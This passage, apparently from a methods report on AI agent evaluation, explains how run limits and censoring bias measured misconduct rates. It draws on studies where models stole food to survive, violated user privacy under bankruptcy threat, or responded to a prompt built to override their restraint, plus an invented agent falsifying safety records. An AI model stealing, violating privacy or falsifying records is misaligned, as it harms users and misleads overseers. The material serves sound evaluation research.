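DeepSeek-R1 lived longest and committed the most violations, but its longer life alone does not seem to explain its higher total, because it also had the highest rate per day. The models rank in the same order by total violations and by violations per day. GPT-4o's three runs total six days. At DeepSeek-R1's daily rate, it would have committed eight or nine violations in that time, but it committed none. This comparison assumes that violations are spread evenly over a robot's life. If robots start stealing only on the fourth day, most of these robots died too early to do so.

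A second experiment happens to test that possibility. Chen and colleagues made the simulation feed any agent that was about to starve and still had food. The agents then lived for 6 or 7 days, and none of the four models committed a violation under the ordinary prompt. GPT-4o's clean record was therefore not just a result of dying early. DeepSeek-R1's violations disappeared even though it lived twice as long as before, whereas we would expect more violations if early deaths had been hiding misconduct. This suggests that the threat of starvation had caused some of the violations, though with so few runs the difference may be chance.

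That experiment tested a prompt designed to override the models' restraint. With this prompt, the robots committed between 181 and 244 violations. GPT-4o's robot also lived for 9 days instead of 6, but the extra three days can't explain a rise from 0 to 27 violations per day.

### A company that can go bankrupt

Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, had models play repeated games in which the profitable choice is the unethical one. In one game, two rival companies decide each month whether to respect their users' privacy. If both respect it, they split the new customers equally. If only one violates it, that company gets 75% of them. If both violate it, a scandal reduces the market to 60 customers, and each gets 30. In half the experiments, a company that earns less than 20 in any month goes bankrupt, which ends the run.

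In these simulations, the ethical choice can end the run. A company that respects privacy gets 25% of the market against an opponent that always violates it. In a market of 76 customers, it gets 19 and goes bankrupt, whereas violating privacy would have earned it 30. Statisticians call this informative censoring, because the point at which observation stops depends on how the agent tends to behave.

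The study's morality score is the share of rounds in which the agent makes the ethical choice or, in a second type of game, the share of its money that it contributes. All nine models scored lower on average when they could go bankrupt. Backmann and colleagues also report a survival rate, which is the share of risky rounds that an agent survived, not the share of runs that lasted to the end. In the games with an ethical framing, this rate ranged from 52% for GPT-4o-mini, the most ethical model, to 100% for Qwen-3-235B-A22B, the least ethical. The more ethical models therefore probably lost more rounds to bankruptcy.

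Whether those lost rounds could have caused the lower scores depends on whether the score counts only the rounds the agent played. The published averages suggest that it does. In the privacy game and others with the same structure, every five-run average without bankruptcy is a multiple of 1/60, which fits runs of 12 rounds. With bankruptcy, DeepSeek-R1 has one average of 4.0% with a standard deviation of 8.9, which would fit four runs scoring 0% and one scoring 20%. A run that ended after five rounds could score 20%, which is impossible over 12 rounds.

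A score calculated this way tends to overstate how ethical an agent is. For example, an agent might make the ethical choice at random half the time and go bankrupt the first time it does so. Half of its runs would end after one round with a score of 100%, a quarter would end after two rounds with 50%, and so on. Its average score would be 69%, although its true rate is 50%. Early endings should therefore have raised the scores in the bankruptcy condition, but the scores fell, so the fall is probably real and may be larger than reported.

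The games against an opponent that always makes the ethical choice provide cleaner evidence. An agent in those games gets at least half the market, so it goes bankrupt only if there are fewer than 40 customers, and the example in the prompt has 88 customers. All the averages are also consistent with runs that lasted the full 12 rounds. Even so, the mere possibility of bankruptcy cut Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate of ethical choices from 100% to 1.7% in the privacy game, and from 95% to 16.7% in a game about environmentally harmful products. Other models changed less, and Llama-3.3-70B became slightly more ethical in the privacy game.

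### How the threat alone changes choices

*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) uses a mathematical model called a survival bandit to explain why an agent might behave differently long before it runs out of resources. A bandit is a standard model of repeated choice between options with uncertain rewards. In the survival version, rewards add to the agent's budget, losses reduce it, and the process stops when the budget reaches zero.

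An agent with budget b can't lose more than b, so a reward R counts for it as max(−b, R). The value of an action then has two parts:

value = expected capped reward now + expected value of continuing

The cap makes large losses matter less, which favours risky actions. The second part is zero if the agent runs out of resources, which favours cautious actions.

In one example, an assistant's budget is its user's satisfaction, and the user leaves when it reaches zero. The last column gives the expected reward after the cap.

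| Assistant's reply | Effect on satisfaction | Expected reward | Expected reward with 10 points left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90%: +10; 10%: −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | 95%: +10; 5%: −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is the best for the user on average. But if the assistant has 10 points and one turn left, it does best to give the very detailed answer, because it can lose only the 10 points it has, even if the penalty is 100.

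When many turns remain, the assistant scores better on average by avoiding risk. At about 7 points per turn, 200 more turns are worth about 1,400 points, so a 5% chance of losing them lowers the expected score by about 70 points. That is far more than the 8 points the assistant gains by giving the risky, very detailed answer instead of asking for more detail. In Jarne Ornia and colleagues' calculations, the assistant stops choosing the risky answer once the horizon is somewhere between 100 and 200 turns.

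Proofs for the general case show that an agent with a large enough budget chooses the action with the highest expected reward. With a small budget, it puts survival first if the horizon is long and ignores possible losses if the end is near. Larger penalties for a disaster don't deter an agent that can't pay them, so the designer has to make a safe alternative more attractive.

These proofs assume a perfectly rational agent that knows all the odds and has a single resource. They identify the best choices for such an agent, so they don't establish what a language model will do, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet's response to the possibility of bankruptcy is the kind of change they predict. A limit can affect every run even if no agent ever reaches it. If no run ends early, an evaluator can rule out lost opportunities, but not an effect of the limit on the agents' choices. Lengthening a run to give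 agents more opportunities may also change how they choose, if they know the new horizon.

### Separating choice from opportunity

The simplest way to isolate the effect of scarcity on choice is to compare agents over a period before any of them could have run out of resources. In DECIDE-SIM, one would count uses of the grid in the first nine turns of each condition, leaving out the few agents that gave power away. Mohammadi and Yavari have published all 570 logs, so anyone could make this comparison. The method works only if agents have time to get to the choice within that period.

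A new experiment could vary the two effects separately. The evaluator tells all agents that they will shut down at zero, gives some of them a small supply and others a large one, and in half of the runs secretly lets agents continue past zero:

| | Agent stops at zero | Agent continues past zero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small supply | Choice and opportunity both change | Only choice changes |
| Large supply | Comparison group | Comparison group |

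The difference between small and large supplies in the right-hand column is the effect of scarcity on choice, and the difference between the two cells in the top row is the effect of lost turns. An agent that notices it is still active at zero will stop believing the threat, so its later turns are weak evidence of how it behaves under pressure. Chen and colleagues' automatic feeding is close to this experiment, but it kept the robots alive by removing their hunger as well.

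A third option is to measure a single early decision. Chen and colleagues also gave the robot no food, its owner 10 units and the other human 100, and then examined only the robot's plan for the first day. In ten such plans, DeepSeek-R1 included 36 violations, o4-mini 2 and DeepSeek-V3 none. No robot could die before it had made its plan, so the differences between models can't come from unequal lifespans. However, the result doesn't show how many violations were due to scarcity without a matching set of plans made with equal food. A robot also may not carry out its plan.

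## How to count runs that never reached the decision

In the invented depot evaluation, agent B used up its actions in 70 of 100 runs before the manager asked it to falsify the safety record. The evaluator still has to enter something in the results for those runs. There are four usual choices, and each produces a rate that answers a different question:

| Entry for a run that never reached the request | Agent A | Agent B | Question that the rate answers |
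| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 18% | 12% | Under this budget, what share of runs contain a falsified record? |
| Failure | 28% | 82% | Under this budget, what share of runs end without the agent having refused? |
| Not applicable | 20% | 40% | In runs that reach the request under this budget, how often does the agent falsify the record? |
| Right-censored | 18% | 12% | How likely is the agent to have falsified the record by its 40th action? |

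Right-censoring means recording only that an event had not happened by the time observation stopped. In the depot, it gives the same figures as counting the missing runs as "safe", because they all stop at the same action, but the two methods can differ when runs stop at different times. Readers probably want to know how often each agent would falsify the record if every run reached the request, and none of the four rates shows this.

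### Safe or failed

Counting a run that never reached the decision as "safe" is right if the agent will have the same budget in real use. For most other purposes, it rewards slowness and incompetence. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, warn that an agent that fails at its task may falsely appear safe because it never gets far enough to leak anything.

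Counting a run that never reached the decision as a failure makes sense in a test of skill. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 178 requests that users had sent to a commercial science agent, and three language models graded the 1,602 runs. Of the transcripts, 258 (16.1%) were truncated, mostly because the conversation had filled the context window. None of the 258 satisfied a majority of the graders, and their average score was 2.18 out of 10, compared with 6.73 for the rest. A user would have got little from these runs, so a low score matches the user's experience.

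Dropping the truncated runs would raise the overall success rate from 40% to 48%, and the weakest models would gain most. Nemotron 3 Ultra had 64.6% of its runs truncated and Muse Spark 1.2 had 52.8%, while none of the top four models exceeded 3.9%. Context window size alone does not explain Muse Spark's low ranking, because Gemini 3.6 Flash has a window of the same size, about a million tokens, and had no truncated runs. Muse Spark's tool calls failed 26% of the time, and the graders noted "tool thrashing" in 30.5% of its assessments, compared with 5.1% overall. It seems to have filled its window through its own inefficiency, so it is fair to count those runs against it in a test of skill.

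In a test of conduct, the same entry records an agent as misbehaving when it had no chance to. In most of the runs behind Agent B's 82%, nobody asked it to do anything wrong.

*Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) is partly a test of skill and partly a test of conduct. A main agent hands parts of a task to subagents and keeps working while their results come in. Each of the 200 tasks has one key result, such as a late correction or a duplicate report, and a score from 0 to 100 measures how well the main agent responds to it. The main agent scores zero if it ends the run before the key result arrives. This rule is defensible because an agent that delegates work ought to wait for it. In one run, Qwen3.5 27B sent its final answer while a subagent still held a required set of plans. The shutdown cancelled the subagent, and the task failed.

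Including the zeros mixes two faults in one average. An average score of 9 could come from an agent that always receives the key result and responds very badly, or from one that receives it half the time and averages 18 when it does. The lowest averages in the benchmark, 8.6 for duplicate reports and 12.2 for failed subagents, include zeros of this kind. Zeng and colleagues list this as a limitation and caution that these averages don't by themselves show that agents find it hard to preserve finished work.

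Zero is also a lower score than an agent would get for ignoring the result. In a check on the scoring, three models continued from the point of delivery without access to the key result. They averaged between 3.7 and 16.1 points, because carrying on as before sometimes leaves good work intact. The benchmark's software already logs whether each key result reached the main agent, so evaluators could report the share of runs in which it arrived beside the score without extra logging.

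### Not applicable

Baek and colleagues at the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea tested three unnamed models on 12 office and customer-service tasks. A language model graded each run by answering specific questions, such as whether a message to a delivery partner left out the customer's payment status. If the agent never posted the message, the grader marked the question "NA". The study excludes these marks from the safety percentage and reports their share separately as "Safety-NA", which ranged from 0.0% to 19.1%.

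Readers can use this second figure to work out the results under the other codings. The next table shows these results for the Korean institute's runs of its own six scenarios, with 350 safety questions per model. The last two columns are calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Safety-NA | Safe, leaving out NA | Safe, if NA counts as safe | Safe, if NA counts as unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
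| A | 4.6% | 83.8% | 84.6% | 80.0% |
| B | 8.6% | 91.2% | 92.0% | 83.4% |
| C | 19.1% | 80.2% | 84.0% | 64.9% |

Model C looks almost as safe as model A if unanswerable questions count as safe, and 15 points worse if they count as unsafe. Without the NA share, a reader would see only the 80.2% and could not tell how much of the test was missing for model C.

Safety-NA doesn't cover every unmeasured run, because the study excludes runs that hit a limit. When the Singaporean institute ran the Korean scenarios with a cap of 60 steps, this excluded 4, 5 and 8 of the three models' 60 runs each, or 7% to 13%, while Safety-NA was only 2% to 3%. If an agent leaked something early in an excluded run, the results omit that leak too. Many of these runs probably came from a flight-booking scenario, in which the average number of turns reached 59. That scenario tests, among other things, what the agent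 writes in a shared calendar after booking, and a run that stopped at 60 steps may not have got that far.

The main weakness of marking runs "not applicable" is that the result then covers only a selected group, such as the 30 runs in which B read few enough files to reach the decision. A partial remedy is to drop a task for every agent if any agent fails to complete it. Brueckner and colleagues did this for refusals. They sampled 200 requests and kept the 178 that ran to completion under all nine models, so that every average covers the same tasks. This makes the comparison fairer but limits it to requests that none of the nine models declined, and the more cautious the strictest model is, the more requests are dropped for every model.

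### Worst-case bounds

An evaluator can also refuse to guess. If all the missing runs would have been safe, the depot agents' rates are the lowest that the logs allow, and if all of them would have ended in a falsified record, the rates are the highest:

- Agent A: from 18/100 to (18 + 10)/100, or 18% to 28%
- Agent B: from 12/100 to (12 + 70)/100, or 12% to 82%

The width of each range equals the share of runs that never reached the decision, so the range narrows as more runs get that far. Calculating the ranges requires no assumption about what the agent would have done in the missing runs.

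The bounds show that neither agent passes if the evaluator requires a falsification rate below 10%, whatever happened in the missing runs. B's result is close, however, because 12 cases in 100 runs carry a standard error of about 3 points, and the bounds don't include sampling error. The bounds can't show which agent is more likely to falsify a record, because A's range lies entirely inside B's.

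The ranking depends on how B's 70 missing runs would have ended. If at least 17 would have ended in a falsified record, B's total is 29 or more, which is worse than A even in A's worst case. If 5 or fewer would have, B's total is at most 17, which is better than A even in A's best case. Seventeen of 70 is 24%, well below the 40% rate among B's runs that reached the decision. An evaluator who has read B's truncated logs and finds them similar to the others therefore has a reasonable case that B is worse. Reading the logs is necessary because the counts alone are consistent with either ranking.

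### Hazards and the Kaplan-Meier estimate

Bounds treat every truncated run alike, whether it stopped at step 3 or step 300. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for something to happen, makes use of the time for which each run was observed. Its basic quantity is the hazard, the probability that the event happens at a given step if it has not happened before:

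hazard at step t = events at step t / runs still under observation just before step t

The Kaplan-Meier estimate multiplies the chances of getting through each step without the event. In an invented example of ten runs, one has the event at step 5, a limit stops three at step 8, one has the event at step 12, and the other five reach step 15 without it.

| Step | Runs still under observation | Events | Hazard | Estimated share without the event so far |
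| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 1/10 | 90% |
| 12 | 6 | 1 | 1/6 | 90% × 5/6 = 75% |

The estimated share of runs with the event is 25%, whereas a simple count gives 2 in 10, or 20%. The extra 5 points come from the three runs that stopped at step 8. Each run starts with a weight of 10%. When those three stop, the method divides their combined 30% equally among the six that remain, which then count for 15% each. The event at step 12 therefore adds 15 points to the 10 from step 5. This assumes that the three stopped runs would have behaved like the six that continued.

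For the same ten runs, leaving out the three that were stopped gives a failure rate of 2 in 7, or 29%, and counting them as failures gives 5 in 10, or 50%.

This correction works only if some runs continue after others have stopped. In the depot, every missing run stops at action 40 and nothing is observed afterwards, so there are no later runs to reweight. If refusals stay in the denominator, the Kaplan-Meier estimate for B at action 40 is the same as the uncorrected 12%.

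Two studies of patience in language models use these tools on a large scale. Their setting copies the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which children could eat one sweet at once or wait for two. At each step, the agent either takes a reward of 1, which ends its run, or waits. If it waits to the end, it gets 2. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) reports 84,540 trials on eight models. Agents took the early reward in 14,025 of them, which is 16.6%, although the paper gives 17.6%. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) reports 19,200 trials on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in which 24.1% of agents took the early reward.

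Both studies treat agents that waited to the end as right-censored, even though these agents were not interrupted. They had completed the scenario and earned the larger reward, so they could no longer give in. Every agent also faced the choice from the start, so every run reached the decision. Since all the waiting agents are censored at the same last step, the Kaplan-Meier curve should end at the simple proportion of agents that never gave in, about 76% for Flash-Lite.

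What the method adds here is timing. More than half of the Flash-Lite agents that gave in did so at the first opportunity (12.5% of all agents, out of 24.1%). Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral-Small-2505, by contrast, gave in both early and late, so a shorter test would have missed more of their lapses. The studies also fit a regression to the hazard at each step:

log-odds of giving in at step t = baseline for step t + effects of the agent's conditions

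The results are odds ratios, where 1 means no effect. Flash-Lite agents' odds of giving in at any step were 1.42 times as high when they had to question themselves before acting, and 0.78 times as high when they couldn't see what other agents did. Across the eight models, the same ratios were 1.10 and 0.99, so seeing other agents' actions had almost no effect. This kind of regression compares agents step by step, so it suits evaluations where some runs are shorter than others.

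Heavy censoring makes some familiar summaries unusable. Manakina and colleagues report a median time to eating of about 14.8 minutes. This can't be the median for all agents, since three quarters of them never ate, or for those that ate, since more than half of them did so at the first opportunity. The area under the Kaplan-Meier curve, which gives the average number of minutes waited up to the end of the test, remains usable and also comes to about 14.8.

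### When stopping is related to behaviour

The Kaplan-Meier estimate is reliable only if the runs that stopped early would have had the same hazards as those that continued. If a run's stopping time is related to what the agent would have done next, the censoring is informative and the estimate is biased.

*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* accepts a version of this premise for budgets fixed in advance, but not for parser errors or for monitors that stop a run when it seems to be failing. The paper grades agents' running forecasts of their own success. For a given task, it requires the limit to be unrelated to the step at which the run's outcome becomes certain. A fixed step cap meets this requirement because it is the same in every run. On the shopping benchmark WebShop, the paper sets aside 192 of 500 runs because they ended in parser errors. Of the remaining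 308, 145 hit the step cap.

Those 145 runs lasted 30 steps each, while the completed ones averaged 9.9, probably because the capped runs involved harder tasks. So even a fixed cap selects an unusual group of runs, and the premise holds only once the analysis accounts for the task and the log so far. The method also needs the probability that a stopped run would have succeeded, which one could estimate by resuming the run many times from where it stopped. Without that estimate, the paper sets the probability to zero, which counts the run as a failure.

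The premise can also fail under a fixed limit if the limit and the event are measured in different units. Suppose an evaluation caps runs at 60,000 output tokens but records events by step. In 50 of 100 runs, the agent writes 1,500 tokens per step and can take 40 steps. In the other 50, it reasons at length, writes 6,000 tokens per step and stops at step 10. A tempting request comes at step 20. The agent gives in to it in 10% of the terse runs, and would give in to it in 50% of the wordy ones if they lasted that long.

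Only the 50 terse runs are still going at step 20, and the agent gives in during 5 of them, so the Kaplan-Meier estimate is 10%. If every run had enough tokens, the true rate would be 30%. The estimate is too low because the method assumes that the wordy runs would behave like the terse ones, when the agent would in fact give in more often in the wordy runs. If the evaluator instead measures time to the event in tokens rather than steps, every run without an event stops at 60,000 tokens. The estimate is then 5 in 100, which is the correct share of runs in which the agent gives in within that limit.

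A shared clock is still not enough to measure what an agent does at a decision it reaches at its own pace. In the depot, the budget and the events are both counted in actions, and 12% is a sound estimate of the chance that B falsifies the record by action 40. But B's file reading determines how many of those actions come before the manager's request. If the manager has not asked by action 40, B has had no opportunity to give in, and the run is no evidence about how it would respond. The two *K-Bench* models with equal context windows are a real example of how much pace can matter, since the same limit cut off more than half of one model's runs and none of the other's.

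Weighting can repair part of the damage if the logs contain something that predicts both pace and behaviour. Suppose B's 100 invented runs fall into two groups:

| B's runs | Total | Reach the request | Falsify the record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light file reading | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Heavy file reading | 60 | 10 | 2 |

Half of the light-reading runs reach the decision, so each one that does counts as two. One in six heavy-reading runs reaches it, so each one that does counts as six. The weighted estimate is (10 × 2 + 2 × 6)/100 = 32%, compared with the raw 40%. This is inverse probability of censoring weighting, one of two techniques that *Proper Scoring Rules* recommends for informative stops. The other, doubly robust estimation, adds a model to predict the missing outcomes. Its estimate is valid if either the weights or the predictions are right.

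Weighting works only if, within each group, the runs that reach the request are typical of those that don't, and every group has at least some runs that reach it. If no heavy-reading run reached the request, the evaluator would have nothing to weight for that group and would have to report the bounds instead.

### Runs that could never have reached the decision

The ten-run example gave 25% because a limit stopped three runs in which the event could still have happened. Suppose instead that the agent had finished its work and ended the run at step 8 in those three cases. The event could then never happen in them, and the correct rate would be 2 in 10, or 20%. The times in the log are the same either way, so the evaluator has to know why each run ended.

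Medical statisticians call an ending like this a competing event. In a study of hip fractures, a patient who dies can't break a hip later. An analysis that treats the death as censoring estimates how many fractures there would be if nobody died. The usual alternative, cumulative incidence, multiplies each hazard by the share of all runs still going and adds up the results. For the ten runs it gives 1/10 × 100% + 1/6 × 60% = 20%. In agent evaluations, finishing the task is a competing event for most kinds of misconduct, as is going bankrupt or starving inside the simulation.

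Death causes a further difficulty when researchers want to measure something that only living patients have, such as quality of life a year after treatment. For patients who have died, this outcome is undefined rather than missing, a problem statisticians call truncation by death. Comparing the survivors of two treatments can mislead, since the better treatment may keep frailer patients alive and so lower the average among its survivors. Frangakis and Rubin (2002), in *Principal Stratification in Causal Inference*, proposed grouping patients by what would happen to them under each treatment, and comparing the treatments only within a group. For quality of life, the relevant group is the patients who would survive whichever treatment they received.

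The depot example shows how little we may be able to learn about such a group from the data. Suppose again that we run the same invented agent with and without an instruction to check all relevant files, this time once each way in 100 versions of the depot. The agent reaches the request in 90 versions without the instruction and in 30 with it. If the instruction never helps the agent reach the request, those 30 are the versions in which it does so both ways. With the instruction, it falsifies the record in 12 of the 30, or 40%. Without the instruction, it falsifies the record in 18 of 90, but anywhere from none to all of those 18 cases could be among the 30 versions, giving a rate between 0% and 60%. In these 30 versions, the only ones where the comparison makes sense, the instruction may therefore have lowered the rate of falsification by as much as 20 percentage points or raised it by as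 much as 40.

A step limit differs from death in that the evaluator can remove it. Someone could let agent B take a 41st action, so the question of what it would have done at the request has a definite answer. For a robot that has starved in a simulated town, the same question makes sense only if the evaluator changes the rules of that world. The answer may then depend on the change, as with the automatic feeding in *Survival Games*.

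The drug regulators' guideline ICH E9(R1), adopted in 2019, requires researchers to state, when they design a trial, how their research question accounts for each kind of "intercurrent event". These are deaths, changes of medication and other events that happen after treatment begins and affect what the outcome means or whether it exists. Researchers may count the event as a failure, use only the period before it, ask what would have happened without it, restrict the question to patients who would never experience it, or use the final outcome regardless of the event.

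An evaluator who did the same for the depot might write down, before the first run, "the share of runs in which the agent falsifies the record, if it has enough actions to reach the request". The evaluator would then see that they can't measure this share for agent B with a budget of 40 actions unless they make assumptions about 70 runs.

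## How to find truncated runs in the logs

In the invented depot example, we specified that 70 of agent B's runs stopped before the manager's request. A real results file may contain just one score per run, in which case the evaluator has to work out this number from the logs. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) include the stop condition, such as a token budget or a step limit, among the outputs a log should contain. They point out that when timeouts interrupt many runs, a small gain in efficiency can make a large difference to accuracy.

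### What to record for each run

An evaluator needs four facts about every run:

- **Why it ended.** The agent stopped, the scenario finished, a limit cut the run off or something broke. If it was a limit, the log should name which one.
- **How much of each budget it used**, in the unit that the limit counts.
- **The step at which the decision point arrived**, if it did.
- **What the agent did about it**, and how many steps it had left.

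Logs are most likely to lack a record of the decision point's arrival, since the decision point is specific to each test. In the depot test, the simulation sends the manager's message, so it can also log when the message enters the agent's input. This is more reliable than searching the transcript afterwards for words the manager might have used. If the temptation is in a file instead, the software can log the first tool result that contains the file's text.

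The procedure below sorts runs by how they ended and whether they reached the decision. In the depot, falsifying the record takes two actions, opening it and editing it.

```
needed = 2        # actions it takes to falsify the record

for each run:
    ending  = agent stopped | scenario finished | limit (which?)
              | error (whose?) | unknown
    used    = for each budget: amount used / amount allowed
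    arrived = step at which the request entered the agent's input, or none
    left    = last step - arrived

    if arrived is none:
        reached = no
    else if the agent refused or edited the record:
        reached = yes
    else if ending is a limit or an error, and left < needed:
        reached = no
    else:
        reached = yes

    add 1 to table[agent, condition, ending, reached]

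for each agent and condition:
    print the table of endings by reach
    plot the run lengths, and the use of each budget
    read 10 random runs from each cell, or all if there are fewer
```

For the depot, the result might look like this:

| Invented depot example | A, reached | A, not reached | B, reached | B, not reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent stopped or scenario finished | 84 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
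| Step limit | 6 | 10 | 12 | 70 |
| Error or unknown | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The limit stopped 82 of B's runs, but in 12 of them B had already answered the manager. Those 12 runs are still good evidence about B's conduct. An evaluator who dropped every truncated run would lose them, along with 6 of A's runs.

If B had 70 runs in the top-row cell for agents that stopped without reaching the request, the observed falsification rate would still be 12%. But instead of raising the budget, the evaluator would have to find out why B was ending its runs early.

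### What Inspect does at a limit

Standard software already logs some of these facts. According to UK AISI's documentation for Inspect, a message limit of 30 stops the model once the conversation reaches 30 messages. Inspect then scores the output so far, so a scorer that checks only for forbidden actions could return "safe".

Inspect doesn't treat this as an error, so a search for failed runs won't find it. The evaluator has to look at how much of each budget the run used. Inspect's log has four fields for this:

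| Field | What it holds |
| --- | --- |
| `turn_count` | Number of calls to the model |
| `token_limit` | The token budget, if there was one |
| `token_limit_type` | Which tokens count, for example only output tokens |
| `token_limit_usage` | Tokens used, counted in the same way as the limit |

Two of them, `turn_count` and `token_limit_usage`, appear by default in the table of runs that Inspect can export for analysis. The others need one extra line of code each. If no token limit was set, `token_limit_usage` is empty even if the run used tokens.

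Searching for runs that used exactly 100% of a budget will miss some truncated runs, because the software checks limits only at certain moments. With a limit of 30 messages, Inspect stops a run at 30 if it checks when the agent is about to call the model, but at 31 if it checks when a message is added. It checks token limits when the agent calls the model, so one long reply can take a run well past its budget. Limits on working time are looser still, since they exclude time spent waiting, and a run can last much longer than the limit. It is safer to flag every run that used at least 95% of any budget and then read the borderline ones.

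Evaluators can also set a limit on one part of an agent's code, such as a single subtask. If the subtask exceeds its limit and the code catches the resulting error, the subtask ends but the run continues and may finish normally. Inspect's function for checking remaining limits covers only those on the whole run, so evaluators have to log these cutoffs separately.

### Run lengths that pile up

When a log doesn't record why a run ended, the distribution of run lengths often reveals a limit. Runs stopped by a step limit all have the same length, while the lengths of other runs vary. In the depot, B might have one or two runs at each length from 30 to 39 actions and then 82 runs at exactly 40, a jump that nothing in the task itself would explain.

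*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025), by UK AISI's Science of Evaluation team, describes an evaluation in which many of one model's runs ended at about the same length. Nine anonymised models each made ten attempts at each of 71 cybersecurity puzzles, 6,390 runs in all. The agent had to find and submit a hidden piece of text, called a flag. A run ended when the agent submitted the correct flag, filled its context window or had used 2.5 million tokens. For one model, B4, about 30% of the runs were around 800 messages long.

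The team read these runs and found that 95% of B4's messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 repeated the refusal until the budget ran out, usually by typing it into the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

Run lengths clustered around the same number of messages even though the evaluation had no message limit. Presumably the refusals were so short and similar that each run used tokens at nearly the same rate and reached the token limit after about as many messages. Run lengths are therefore worth plotting in messages, steps and tokens, whichever unit the limit applies to.

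How to interpret these runs depends on what the evaluation is testing. UK AISI was testing skill, and concluded that it couldn't say whether B4 could solve puzzles it hadn't attempted. If it had been testing whether B4 would help with hacking, the decision point would have been the first message, and the runs would have contained a very clear refusal. Marking them "not observed" because they ended at a limit would have left that refusal out of the results.

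### An audit of eight models

*What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* shows how much the treatment of unfinished runs can change a published score. The study tested whether the labels that evaluation software attaches to a run, such as "correct" or "checked its work", match what happened in it. Eight models were given school arithmetic problems and a calculator that returned a wrong result in 15% of calls. Each model attempted 500 problems twice, for up to 1,000 runs per model, with a limit of 50 steps per run.

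For most models, limits hardly mattered. Four had no runs stopped at the step limit, and three others had 2, 5 and 14. The exception was nemotron-3-ultra:

| Nemotron-3-ultra | Runs |
| --- | --- |
| Correct answer | 831 |
| Wrong answer | 41 |
| Stopped at the step limit | 79 |
| Stopped without an answer | 49 |

The model was correct in 83.1% of all runs, which ranks it seventh of the eight models. It was correct in 95.3% of the 872 runs that produced an answer, which is higher than the 94.5% that the best of the other models scored over all its runs. With unlimited steps, its accuracy could be anywhere from 83.1%, if it got all 128 unfinished problems wrong, to 95.9%, if it got them all right.

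The 79 runs and the 49 runs need separate entries because more steps might have helped the first group but would not obviously have helped the second. They are also easy to confuse, because the study's results table defines censored runs as including both kinds but gives only 79 for this model. A reader who subtracted 79 from the total would calculate an accuracy of 90.2%.

The study proposes storing several things beside every automatic label: the evidence for it, whether the question applied to the run at all, whether something cut the run off, any known risks of error and any correction by a human reviewer. The correction doesn't overwrite the original label, so readers can see both. For one of agent B's 70 missing runs in the depot, the entry might be:

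| Invented entry | |
| --- | --- |
| Label | No falsified record found |
| Evidence | 40 actions logged, none of which edits the inspection file |
| Did the question apply? | No, the request never arrived |
| Cut off? | Yes, by the step limit at action 40 |
| Known risks | None |
| Human correction | None |

Anyone who later calculates B's falsification rate can then filter on the third row.

An entry of "did not apply" can be wrong. In a pilot for the study, the software checked whether the calculator's errors had spread into later steps. For nemotron-3-ultra, its result was inconclusive in 56 of 155 cases. After the researchers extended it to recognise more ways of writing a number, only 6 cases from the same runs remained inconclusive. An evaluator who finds that few runs reached the decision should therefore check some of the others by hand, in case the software failed to recognise the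 request.

### Endings that look alike

**A run can stop because the software that serves the model failed.** In the same study, 340 of 1,000 runs by Mistral-Large-3-675B ended this way. The harness required a tool call on the first turn, but in 322 of the 340 runs the model replied in prose. In a separate chemistry test, 359 runs by gpt-oss-20b ended because the server passed on the model's tool calls as plain text. On the version of the test without planted faults, the model scored 52% when such runs were counted as failures and 97% on the runs that the server handled correctly.

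The study leaves these runs out of its scores and reports the share that remains, which was 66% for Mistral on the arithmetic problems. Excluding them is reasonable for arithmetic. In a test of conduct, however, a model that writes prose instead of calling a tool may be refusing, and an evaluator who removed all such runs as technical faults could remove the most cautious ones.

The software can also miss an answer that is present. Llama-3.1-70B left out the required answer line in 25 of 840 chemistry runs, but in 17 of those 25 it stated the correct value in a sentence.

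**Caps inside a single action.** Some agents act by writing short Python programs, each of which can call tools many times. In *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts*, May, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) varied how many tool calls one program could make. Their agent had to inspect items with hidden values and choose the most valuable set under a weight limit. They had trained the agent, the small model Qwen3-8B, to rely on variables persisting from one action to the next, and they also ran it in a setting that erased them after each action.

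| | Up to 80 calls per action | Up to 25 calls per action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variables survive | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Variables erased | 0.61 | 0.07 |

Each figure is the value of the chosen items as a share of the best possible value, averaged over 25 tasks. In the worst case, the inner cap caused the poor result, and four times as many turns did not help. The cap interrupted the agent halfway through its inspections, the reset erased its notes, and the agent started again from the beginning. It hit the inner cap in 71% of its logged steps, compared with 4% under the larger cap. Someone who only counted how runs ended would blame the turn limit, because the agent used up its 40 turns in 23 of the 25 runs.

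An evaluator should therefore log every cap that a run hits, including those that don't end it. May and colleagues also show how to estimate a cap's effect before imposing it. They replayed the actions from the runs with the larger cap and counted how many a cap of 25 would have split. In the item task, it would have split 53% of them. In a task about diagnosing a hidden rule, it would have split none, because the agent had already divided that work into small pieces.

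**Turns that leave no step in the log.** In the same study, a failed call to the model or a rejected reply used up a turn without executing anything. The runs with surviving variables and the smaller cap averaged 13.2 turns but only 9.8 logged steps. A run could use all 40 of its turns and log only 30 steps, so a plot of logged steps would hide the pile-up of runs at the cap. Inspect instead records one turn per call after any retries, so a cap of 40 turns can mean different things in two evaluations.

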